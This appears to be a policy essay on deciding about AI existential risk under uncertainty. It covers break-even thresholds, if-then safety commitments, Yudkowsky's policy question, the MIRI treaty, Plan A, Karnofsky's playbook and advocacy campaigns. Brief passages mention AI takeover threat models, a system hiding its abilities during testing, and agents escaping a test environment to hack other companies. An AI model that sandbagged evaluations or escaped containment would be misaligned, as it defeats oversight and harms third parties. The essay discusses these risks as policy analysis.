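This is true when p is above the break-even probability of 5/85, or about 5.9%. Two people who put the danger at 10% and 50% can therefore agree to restrict AI without settling their disagreement. Someone who puts it at 3% should oppose the restriction, and the decision would be the same if the figure were 0.003%.

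The same threshold provides a decision rule for Belief and Plausibility. Denœux reviews several rules for triplets, which differ mainly in how they treat ignorance. A pessimistic rule counts all ignorance as danger, an optimistic rule counts none of it, and the equal division described earlier counts half. The table applies these rules to Lohn's two experts.

| Share of ignorance counted as danger | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
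|---|---|---|
| All | 25%: restrict | 99.7%: restrict |
| Half | 25%: restrict | 49.9%: restrict |
| None | 25%: restrict | 0.1%: do not restrict |

A government advised by the fully informed expert should restrict AI under every rule. If the other expert advises it, the decision depends on how cautious the government is about what it does not know. A more flexible rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, lets the government choose the share of ignorance to count as danger. The government should restrict AI if it chooses more than 5.8%, which is almost the same as the break-even probability. Denœux notes that this share can be interpreted as the decision-maker's own probability that the unknowns will turn out badly. Under that interpretation, the government is again relying on a single probability, which the triplet was meant to replace.

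Dividing the ignorance equally still requires that choice. If the government splits the danger into an AI takeover and human misuse of AI, it has three outcomes instead of two. The danger then receives two-thirds of the ignorance, and the estimate rises from 49.9% to 66.5% without any new evidence.

Aryeh Englander, who has worked on modelling AI risk as part of a doctorate, recommends first finding the thresholds, the probabilities at which a decision would change, and only then looking for a plausible range of risk estimates. If a government would adopt the same policy at any risk between 10% and 90%, and every credible estimate falls in that range, the government needs no further analysis. If the range of estimates includes a threshold, analysts next decide whether more research is worthwhile. They can then break the risk into smaller questions and study those that could change the decision.

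Suppose someone thinks the danger is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. Their overall estimate is 11%, so they should restrict AI. A study that revealed the right figure would change their decision only if the figure were 2%, because the expected loss would then be 2 if they left AI alone and 5.3 if they restricted it. The study has an even chance of reducing the expected loss by 3.3, so it is worth at most 1.65, and less if AI becomes more dangerous while they wait for the result.

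A restriction has a higher threshold if it is less effective or more expensive. If the restriction left a loss of 60 instead of 20 when AI is dangerous, the threshold would be 11%, and if it left a loss of 95, the threshold would be 50%. People who agree to use a threshold may still disagree about where it is, mostly because they disagree about how well the policy would work. They can study that by looking at how similar laws have worked, whereas the probability of extinction is harder to study this way.

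### Policies that suit a range of estimates

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* recommends policies compatible with a range of risk estimates that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on the essay accepts this but asks whether governments should also make sure their policies help if the risk is high. A fully robust policy has to do acceptably well in both cases.

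The difference can be large. In the invented example below, a government can do nothing, pay for better defences against cyberattacks, or pay for those defences and restrict AI. Even if AI is safe, the defences bring a small net benefit (a cost of −1) because they also stop ordinary criminals.

| Policy | Cost if AI is safe | Cost if AI is dangerous | Expected cost at 0.1% risk | At 3% | At 50% |
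|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 50.0 |
| Defences | −1 | 90 | −0.9 | 1.7 | 44.5 |
| Defences and restrictions | 4 | 18 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 11.0 |

The defences are better than doing nothing whatever the risk, so even people who cannot agree on any estimate should agree to adopt them. Of the two active policies, only the defences help if the risk is negligible. But if the risk is 50%, a government that adopts only the defences faces four times the expected cost of one that also restricts AI. That a policy helps even when the risk is negligible is therefore a good reason to adopt it, but a poor reason to reject all others. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the burden of proof would still count against the restriction, though on grounds of legitimacy rather than robustness.

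Planners in other fields have developed methods for making choices under deep uncertainty, when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would produce them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes one such method, robust decision making, as testing a strategy against hundreds of possible futures to find where it fails. US defence planners and Dutch flood engineers have used methods like this.

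The British government's experience shows what can go wrong when planners rely on the most likely scenario. Pandemic influenza was at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with Covid-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with an annual probability below one in 100,000. It proposes asking what a government would need to be able to do in many different AI crises, without ranking the crises by likelihood.

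Their pilot study covers four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each, the scenarios differ on three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations. For each scenario, the researchers judged whether a government capability would apply, whether officials could use it in time, and whether it had a substitute. They also rated how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others. They applied several decision rules to these ratings. A no-regret rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without backfiring. A worst-case rule counts only existential scenarios in which the capability is useful and has no substitute.

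Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under every rule except one that counts only capabilities able to stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. If this pattern holds, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on a probability or even a decision rule. The evidence is thin, because Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each no more than twice, and they do not place much weight on the ranking. Their method also concerns what to do once a crisis has begun, which may be too late for the fastest routes to extinction.

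### If-then commitments

A government or company can also postpone an expensive precaution until there is more evidence that it is needed. It can make an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or warning sign appears. People with different estimates of the risk can support the same promise. Someone who thinks AI is safe expects the condition never to be met and so gives up little by agreeing, while someone who is worried expects the precaution to take effect when it is needed.

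Suppose the government in the last table pays for the defences now and promises to add the restrictions if tests reveal dangerous capabilities. The tests would give a timely warning in 90% of cases if AI is dangerous and a false alarm in 10% of cases if it is safe. The average cost is then −0.5 if AI is safe and 25.2 if it is dangerous. At risks of 0.1%, 3% and 50%, the expected costs are −0.5, 0.3 and 12.4. This policy has the lowest expected cost at 3% and close to the lowest at the other two risks, so it is robust, unlike either immediate policy.

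This result holds only if the government keeps its commitment. If it imposed the restrictions after only half of the warnings, the cost if AI is dangerous would rise from 25.2 to 57.6, and the expected cost at a 50% risk would more than double, to 28.4. Tests that miss half of the dangers would have a similar effect. The commitment also doesn't help when a danger gives no warning, for instance if a system hides its abilities during testing.

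The leading AI companies have written commitments of this kind into their safety frameworks, as Mengesha describes. Anthropic assigns its models to AI Safety Levels and requires stronger protections at each higher level. OpenAI's framework has thresholds called High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's has Critical Capability Levels. All three base their thresholds on capabilities rather than on the probability of catastrophe. The frameworks also specify who decides and what evidence they must document.

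Published thresholds are still hard to compare. Mengesha and colleagues note that these differ substantially between developers, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They also warn that, without verification and enforcement, commercial pressure to keep up with rivals tends to override voluntary restraint.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic weakened its most demanding promise, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, in a policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The publication Transformer also reported the change, in *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

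There is a reasonable case for the change, since a unilateral pause may remove little risk while rivals keep building, and a promise that everyone expects the company to break has little value. But the new condition releases Anthropic from its pledge when the race is close, which is also when companies have the most reason to neglect safety. A regulator that had counted on the pledge would now have to estimate how often Anthropic will have a significant lead. Mengesha finds a similar provision in Anthropic's proposals, which allow the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. He thinks this relaxes the company's commitments and does not improve safety.

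In the same month, on 5 February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to reach the High level of its cyber thresholds, as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). In Lohn's terms, OpenAI acted on the Plausibility of the danger without waiting for a strong Belief in it. This is the more cautious way to read a threshold, because a company that waits for proof may get it only after someone has misused the model.

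On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical-level model, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The commitment therefore changed how OpenAI handled the model but did not stop its release. People who wanted the threshold to ensure that dangerous abilities came with protections can count this as a success, but those who expected a company to keep a "Critical" model to itself cannot. OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged when Astra had reached it and chose the safeguards.

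Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. Each plan would specify the trigger, the action and the resources available for it. Mengesha proposes this partly because people cooperate less when they are unsure where a danger begins. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, players who did not know the exact threshold for a catastrophe stopped contributing enough to prevent it, even though they all wanted to avoid it. A company that can read its rivals' plans has less reason to fear being the only one to hold back.

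Companies may resist declaring specific triggers, because vague promises leave them more room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. False alarms could also discredit the triggers and create pressure to relax them. Mengesha therefore suggests that companies put up bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when a declared trigger occurred. The bond would have to be larger than what the company could gain by not acting, and an outsider would have to be able to verify that the trigger had occurred.

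## Working backwards from prevention to a sufficient policy

Planners can also start from an outcome they want to prevent and look for a set of policies that would prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky prefers this approach and has asked people to stop exchanging p(doom) figures. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains his comments and the discussion that followed.

### Yudkowsky's objections and his question

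Yudkowsky says he spent two decades telling people to stop swapping made-up dates at parties for when advanced AI would arrive, and that they then started swapping p(doom) figures instead. One of his five objections to p(doom) is that it doesn't give the risk under a particular course of action, which is the useful figure. Another is that people with the same number can expect completely different things to happen. One person at 30% may expect a company to lose control of its systems, while another expects terrorists to design a virus with AI, and these scenarios need different policies.

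He also thinks that people's intuitions about such risks are at best rough log-odds (logarithms of the odds). On that scale, going from 50% to 90% is as big a step as going from 90% to 98.8%, because each multiplies the odds by nine. Forcing a vague intuition into this form may distort it, so he avoids doing it himself. Most people have also never had the basic calibration training that would make their number meaningful. (A calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time.) Finally, he compares p(doom) to an astrological sign, and thinks that treating it as one makes it harder to consider the underlying facts without social pressure.

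The commenter Orthonormal replied that Yudkowsky had encouraged the habit himself, in an essay that described humanity's chances of success in log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting for changes in log-odds and never gave an absolute number. But how much such a change raises the probability of success still depends on the starting probability.

Yudkowsky would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" The answer can reveal beliefs that aren't apparent from a numerical estimate of the risk.

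| Answer | What the person probably believes |
|---|---|
| No new policy | Catastrophe is very unlikely, or companies will prevent it for their own reasons |
| Safety rules for the leading US companies | Careful developers can make AI safe, and foreign rivals are too far behind to matter |
| A verified worldwide halt | Nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and several countries could build it |
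| No policy would be enough | Dangerous AI will be too cheap for governments to control |

The LessWrong post calls the question a good one but harder to answer than p(doom), because most people already have some implicit sense of how likely doom is, while few have worked out a policy that would prevent it.

### Six steps from an outcome to a policy

Yudkowsky's comments do not include a procedure for answering his question. One way to do it has six steps:

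1. State the outcome to prevent, the period, and the residual risk allowed.
2. List the routes by which the outcome could happen.
3. Find a measure that would close each route.
4. Test whether the measures together bring the risk down to the allowed level.
5. Remove each measure in turn and test again, leaving out any that the rest can do without.
6. Name who could enact and enforce what remains.

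Suppose a planner wants the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2060 to be at most 5%, and assumes that superintelligence will need far more computing power than today's largest systems. The planner sees three ways it could be built: by a company in a known data centre in the United States or China, by someone in another country, or by a government in secret. The planner considers three measures: a ban on large training runs in the United States and China, checked by inspectors; a licensing system that sends AI chips only to inspected data centres; and a rule that companies must publish safety plans. The risks below are invented, and the totals treat the routes as independent.

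| Measures in force | Known data centres | Other countries | Secret projects | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15% | 10% | 46% |
| All three | 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Ban and chip licensing | 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Ban and safety plans | 1% | 15% | 10% | 24% |
| Chip licensing and safety plans | 30% | 1% | 2% | 32% |

All three measures together are sufficient, but the safety plans add nothing, because companies would no longer be training the systems that the plans describe. Dropping either the ban or the licensing system takes the risk far above 5%, so the planner keeps both. The American and Chinese governments would have to enact them. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could control the chips because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or places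 that depend heavily on one of the two.

Suppose instead that a training run costing less than $50 million is enough, and that the key ideas fit into a few published papers. Chip licensing would miss many small projects. With the same two measures, the risk might be 1% from known data centres, 10% from other countries and 50% from secret or small projects, or 55% in total. If restrictions on publishing AI research halved the risk from secret or small projects, the total would still be 33%.

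The planner must then look for harsher measures, accept more risk or settle for a delay. If the 33% risk built up at a constant rate from 2026 to 2060, it would pass 5% after about four years. The measures would be useful only if people could use those years, for example to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

One LessWrong commenter worked through the same two cases, assuming that human-level AI would soon lead to superintelligence and that nobody can reliably align superintelligence. If human-level AI needs much more computing power than current models, the commenter thinks the minimum sufficient policy is a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a joint military treaty between China and the United States. If it needs only a cheap training run, the commenter thinks no policy may be sufficient.

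### Objections to the question

The commenter 1a3orn asked whose policy Yudkowsky had in mind. It could be a United Nations treaty, a set of American regulations, or a strategy magically placed in the minds of the leaders of every top laboratory. The same planner could give a different answer for each. The sixth step only partly addresses this, because a planner who considers the actors last may design a policy that none of them can carry out. It would be safer to name the actors at the start and reconsider them at the end.

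1a3orn also objected to looking for a single policy, because several measures might be sufficient together even if none is sufficient alone, and because the search for one answer could draw attention to dramatic actions. Another commenter replied that "X and Y" is also a policy, so a set of measures is a valid answer. The ban and the licensing system in the example are such a set.

Prevention is also a matter of degree. One commenter could not tell whether Yudkowsky was asking for a policy that leaves a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of extinction. Another thought this was needlessly intellectual, since someone who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that a new hinge will work. But the question matters more than this reply allows, because the answer determines which policy is sufficient. In the invented example, the risk without any measures is 46%,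 so a 50% limit on the risk would require no policy. A 30% limit would require only the ban, and a 5% limit would require chip licensing as well.

Commenters proposed several thresholds for a sufficient policy. One suggested that a policy would be sufficient if preventing extinction from AI were no longer close to being civilisation's top priority. Someone else replied that the largest problems rarely lose that much priority, and that a world with a good policy might still spend heavily on AI safety. Another suggestion was to keep the risk no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. One commenter remembered Yudkowsky saying he would accept any solution that left at most a 50% chance of doom, but could not find the source.

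Whatever the limit, testing whether a policy meets it requires estimating the risk that would remain under that policy. Yudkowsky's complaints about rough intuitions and untrained forecasters therefore apply to his own question. His question still improves on p(doom) in one respect, because it ties the estimate to a policy.

The words "necessary and sufficient" cause a separate problem. If the planner's limit were 35%, either the ban or chip licensing would be sufficient alone, so neither would be necessary. One commenter therefore proposed asking for a minimal sufficient policy, meaning one that would stop being sufficient if any part were removed. There can be several of these, and they can differ greatly in cost. Knowing the minimum is useful in a negotiation because it shows which parts a government cannot trade away, though another person saw no virtue in doing the minimum to prevent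 extinction.

A policy that minimises the danger from AI might increase other dangers. One commenter would ask which AI policy most reduces existential risk from all sources combined. People who worry more about pandemics or nuclear war, and think AI could help prevent them, might answer that governments should do nothing or even speed up AI development.

1a3orn's most general objection is that a preferred policy, like a p(doom), is a conclusion drawn from a model of how AI will develop. Exchanging conclusions may help to build a coalition but does little to explain the models. But another commenter said that his argument with someone about the value of free speech was getting nowhere until he described the rules he wanted for social media, and then they quickly agreed. Talking about policies can therefore produce agreement, but neither person seems to have learned why they had disagreed,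 which supports 1a3orn's objection. People who want to compare models should exchange not only their final policies but also their lists of routes and their reasons for thinking each measure would work.

### The treaty in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, gives example wording. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has published a similar agreement that would prevent the development of superintelligence until people can develop it safely.

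The agreement closes the main route by limiting computing power. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), governments would monitor training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit any above 10²⁴. They would also prohibit post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes a model poses a systemic risk.

To make hidden training difficult, the treaty also covers any computing cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. *Article II* of the book's draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work on a task together. It puts the capacity of 16 H100s at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster just small enough to fall outside the treaty would take a week to reach the monitoring level and two years to reach the prohibited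 one.

The low limit makes the treaty less dependent on the assumption that dangerous AI needs enormous computing power. An H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, so 16 of them cost about half a million dollars. The $50 million spent on the training run in the second example would buy about a hundred times as many. That run would be illegal, though inspectors would still have to find it. The treaty would fail if a cluster costing much less than half a million dollars were enough to build dangerous AI, or if people could hide larger clusters.

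On political will, the draft assumes that major governments already recognise the danger. It is presented as an illustration by people who say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts major drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would lose money. The paper still recommends the agreement because it considers a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

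A treaty that only some countries joined could still be useful. MIRI's proposal offers members supervised computing power and safe applications of AI, and puts countries that stay out at a disadvantage. This could slow the remaining projects and make them easier to detect. But someone who believes that superintelligence built by anyone would kill everyone should expect a partial treaty only to delay extinction.

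### Plan A

The AI Futures Project worked backwards from a different outcome. It wants the world to build superintelligence eventually, but slowly enough to make it safe and to avoid giving a few people overwhelming power. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. This Plan A is different from the one in his own earlier Plans A to E.

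Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, described four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. The two countries would buy time by preventing AI systems from improving one another at runaway speed. They would make AI research completely transparent, so others could check it for dangerous practices. They would spread access to AI widely, which should follow from the first two principles because other companies and countries could catch up. They would keep the arrangement reversible in case it broke down.

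The plan relies on the same concentration of chips as the first worked example. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. In the mid-2030s, they would pause development once AI was about as capable as the best human experts, keep those systems in secure data centres, and use them for alignment research. If that research failed, the pause could continue indefinitely.

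One reason the AI Futures Project does not want to go slower is that international agreements tend to collapse. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% of chips could also reach superintelligence on its own after more than a decade. Chips and training methods keep improving too, and once someone can train dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, neither government could verify that the other was complying. Plan A therefore has to finish before conditions change from those of the first worked example to those of the second.

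Some readers think the second one could arrive early. In the LessWrong discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader expects researchers to discover a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wants criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods, the opposite of Plan A's transparency. One reply was that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. Another was that if the two governments secretly shared such a method, each could run superintelligence without the other knowing. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden improvements that work with little computing power have been rare. This suggests Plan A would have some time, but a single exception could defeat it.

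Kokotajlo cites a risk of total catastrophe of roughly 15% even under Plan A, and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Plan A would therefore be sufficient if the acceptable residual risk is 20%, but not if it is 5%. The group puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Multiplying this by the 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe under the plan gives a 4% to 17% chance that it is adopted and avoids catastrophe.

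Plan A depends on more political will than those odds might suggest, because the scenario assumes the United States has it. Alexander explains that American leaders in the story make only good choices, while other countries act in their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. China's agreement is plausible in the story because China shares some American fears and is losing the race, so it would gain from an enforced tie. A reader of the announcement objected that the scenario assumes that by 2028 American leaders will think about AI as the safety community does. The reader also doubted that such leaders would leave superintelligence to private companies, and pointed out that the scenario does not consider a government takeover of them. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

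The plan also depends on superintelligence being near. The blogger thezvi expects it soon, but writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that anyone who does not should reject Plan A and say so plainly.

If the deal broke down, governments would destroy the data centres built since it began. Otherwise they would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they paused. If governments never reach a deal, Kokotajlo recommends smaller steps they can take now, including tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers. Rodriguez and Cox report that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects American regulation to slow both countries, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress.

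The scenario also describes fallback plans and one stricter alternative, which a column by the company TIMEWELL summarises. In Plan B the United States sabotages China's AI programme, in Plan C it uses some of its lead to work on safety, and in Plan D it races at full speed. Plan S is an indefinite halt, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. A reader's *Executive summary* gives two reasons for preferring Plan A to Plan S: an indefinite halt would probably collapse within years or decades, and the risk of a successful secret project would grow the longer the halt lasted. The choice is not settled even inside the AI Futures Project, where one member wrote in the LessWrong discussion that Plan S is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

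### Karnofsky's playbook

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, doubts that people need a plan of this kind. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), he argues that a plan suits a goal such as starting a company, which people will almost certainly fail to reach unless they take several definite steps. He thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if efforts to prevent one hardly grow, so he prefers a playbook, a collection of measures that each improve the odds.

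*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* covers four kinds of measures: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI projects, and information security to protect AI systems from theft. Karnofsky explains how a small improvement in each could help, and how a large success in any one could put humanity in a very good position even if the other three were going badly.

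The playbook needs much less political will than a treaty. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argues that a single AI company can develop cheap safety measures that its rivals might copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather data on what advanced AI can do. He had joined Anthropic by then, so his argument also supports his employer's strategy. The playbook has no single target, and any measure that succeeds helps even if the others fail. But it also doesn't set a level of residual risk, so it does not answer Yudkowsky's question.

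The choice between a plan and a playbook depends heavily on the starting risk. Karnofsky thinks humanity is handling advanced AI about as badly as possible, but still gives roughly even odds that things go well, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. Suppose a playbook contains four measures that each halve the odds of catastrophe, while a plan has four essential parts, each with an independent 70% chance of success. The plan has a 24% chance of succeeding in every part and removing all the risk, and otherwise it achieves nothing.

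| Starting risk | Risk with the playbook | Risk with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 38% |
| 99% | 86% | 75% |

With these invented figures, someone who shares Karnofsky's even odds should choose the playbook, and someone almost certain of catastrophe should choose the plan. Both could therefore be reasoning correctly from their own estimates.

The comparison assumes that every measure in the playbook helps. Karnofsky acknowledges that careful AI projects are highly controversial, and that many people concerned about existential risk assume they do more harm than good. A careful company might, for example, speed up the race by joining it. If careful projects doubled the odds of catastrophe instead of halving them, the playbook would reduce a 50% risk only to 20%.

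## Working from a target policy to audiences and messages

An advocate who has chosen a target policy, perhaps by working backwards from prevention, still needs someone to enact it. They can plan a campaign by answering six questions in order:

1. What is the target policy?
2. Who can enact it?
3. What would those people have to believe first?
4. Who could convince them?
5. What should the advocate and their allies say?
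6. What should they ask for?

The table lists answers to these questions for two target policies. The audit law would require US companies to let independent experts test their most capable models before release. The halt, which MIRI proposes, would stop all work towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely.

| | Audit law | International halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enact it | Congress and the president | The American and Chinese governments, then other countries that could host a project |
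| What they must believe | Companies can miss or conceal dangers, outsiders can find them, and audits will not cost the country its lead | Superintelligence may come soon, nobody can make it safe, winning the race would not protect the winner, and inspectors would catch a cheat |
| Who could convince them | Auditors, security officials, company staff, voters | National security advisers, leading scientists, other governments |
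| What to say | In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies | If any country builds superintelligence with present methods, every country may lose control of it |
| What to ask for | Sponsor the bill and vote for it | Declare superintelligence a security threat, then open treaty talks |

A senator could vote for the audit law because of one hacking incident, without thinking extinction is likely. Supporting the halt requires all four beliefs. For example, a president who accepts that superintelligence is dangerous but expects China to cheat still has a reason to race. The campaign must also persuade several governments, because a halt would need coordination among all relevant companies and governments, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. To answer doubts about China, MIRI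 has compiled statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures that show a desire to engage on AI governance. These statements are evidence that China might be willing to discuss a halt, but they aren't evidence that it would comply with one.

The two targets also need different estimates of the risk to justify them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the audit law costs each American $20 and removes 1% of the risk of extinction, while a long halt costs each American $1 million in lost income and medical progress and removes 80% of the risk. If we value a life at $10 million, the audit law breaks even when the risk is $20 ÷ (1% × $10 million), or 0.02%. The halt breaks even at $1 million ÷ (80% × $10 million), or 12.5%.

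Someone who shares the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% should therefore support the audit law and reject the halt. Advocates of a halt have to convince people that the danger is large, while advocates of audits don't need to change most people's estimates and can concentrate on showing that audits work. But the audit law in this example may be easy to pass partly because it removes only 1% of the risk.

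### MIRI and the full message

In 2024 MIRI moved its main effort from technical alignment research to policy, communications and technical governance. The single objective of its communications plan, published that year, is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Policymakers usually compromise, and MIRI fears that compromise would weaken any serious law until it was useless. It expects them to pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

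MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff. Some of them cannot check its claims, so MIRI also wants to reach the advisers they consult, especially those with national security experience. It addresses the general public because elected politicians want to please voters. It also keeps talking to technical experts, partly because only they can hold its arguments to a high standard.

MIRI gives three reasons for being blunt with all of these audiences. Many other organisations already take the pragmatic approach, and some of their staff agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public. Audiences recognise ordinary political manipulation and have become numb to it. Most importantly, MIRI thinks a diluted message cannot motivate people to do something as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. It accepts that some people may dismiss it or stop inviting it in the short term. MIRI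 plans to "shatter" rather than shift the Overton window, which is the range of policies that politicians can support in public without seeming absurd.

MIRI also makes a smaller request, which is for governments and companies to build an "off-switch": the controls on computing power and the procedures they would need to halt dangerous development later. Someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary today could agree to this, since building the off-switch doesn't itself stop anything. MIRI can therefore make more modest requests while still refusing to compromise on what it says about the danger.

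MIRI's objective has changed little since 2024, but its public material has grown. In its December fundraiser, MIRI (2025) describes one team that alerts the world to the danger and another that works on governance, both aiming to stop the race through international coordination. The 2024 plan called for a short book for general readers, which became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's newsletter *Announcing* (2026) lists a news channel called AI StopWatch, long interviews with British outlets, an appearance on Fox News and six new governance papers. MIRI's wording can be slightly less absolute than the book's title. In May, MIRI (2026) wrote that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

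In 2024, MIRI said it found the effects of its various channels hard to measure, so it chose to try many of them. Book sales or television appearances could show that people had heard the message, but not whether any official had moved closer to supporting a treaty.

### ControlAI's briefings and their results

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, contacts lawmakers directly. Its Direct Institutional Plan is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process about extinction risk and ask each to take a public position. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026), who originated the plan, defends it against people who thought politicians would refuse to listen.

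Alfour divides advocacy into four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them to care, and getting them to act. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest step, because lawmakers already want everyone to stay alive. Most of them, though, have never heard of superintelligence or the policies that might prevent it. He says most AI policy organisations still behave as if persuasion were the obstacle, which is why they worry so much about respectability and the Overton window. He calls the habit of finding sophisticated reasons not to tell lawmakers about superintelligence and these policies "the Spectre", and thinks it has diverted money and talent from honest advocacy for a decade.

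ControlAI asks British lawmakers to sign a statement that is milder than the group's own aim. The statement cites warnings about extinction from scientists and chief executives, praises specialised AI, and declares that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems but not for a halt, so a lawmaker who signs has accepted the danger but could still prefer an audit law to a halt.

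*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that by March 2026 the organisation had briefed 279 lawmakers and staff in more than 90 US congressional offices. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and another member of Torchbearer Community, gives the most detailed outside comparison, setting ControlAI's British results beside those of eight other campaigns. The table shows three of those campaigns, with the last column calculated from the comparison's figures.

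| Campaign | Signatories | Time taken | Staff working on parliament | Signatories per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and a subject that few lawmakers knew, so 125 signatures in 16 months is a good result. lgonza and the co-author consider its method among the most efficient in the comparison, but their staffing figures for Zero Hour are too uncertain to show that ControlAI did better than Zero Hour. They disclose a conflict of interest: some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI.

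About 48.5% of the lawmakers who had a meeting and were not already supporters signed afterward. They were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email. If all of the roughly 160 meetings had been with different lawmakers who had not yet signed, 48.5% would be about 78 people, and the other 47 or so signatories would have signed by email or before the meeting began. Signing may therefore require little persuasion, as Alfour says, but perhaps because it commits a lawmaker to very little.

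A simple example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a campaign emails 1,000 lawmakers, 160 accept a meeting, half of those sign a statement, and a tenth of the signatories work for a bill, leaving eight active supporters. Persuading everyone at the meetings to sign would only raise that to 16, while getting every signatory to act would raise it to 80. In this example, Alfour would be right that persuading people to sign is not the main obstacle. But persuading a lawmaker to sign is different from persuading them to use their time and political favours on a bill that powerful companies oppose.

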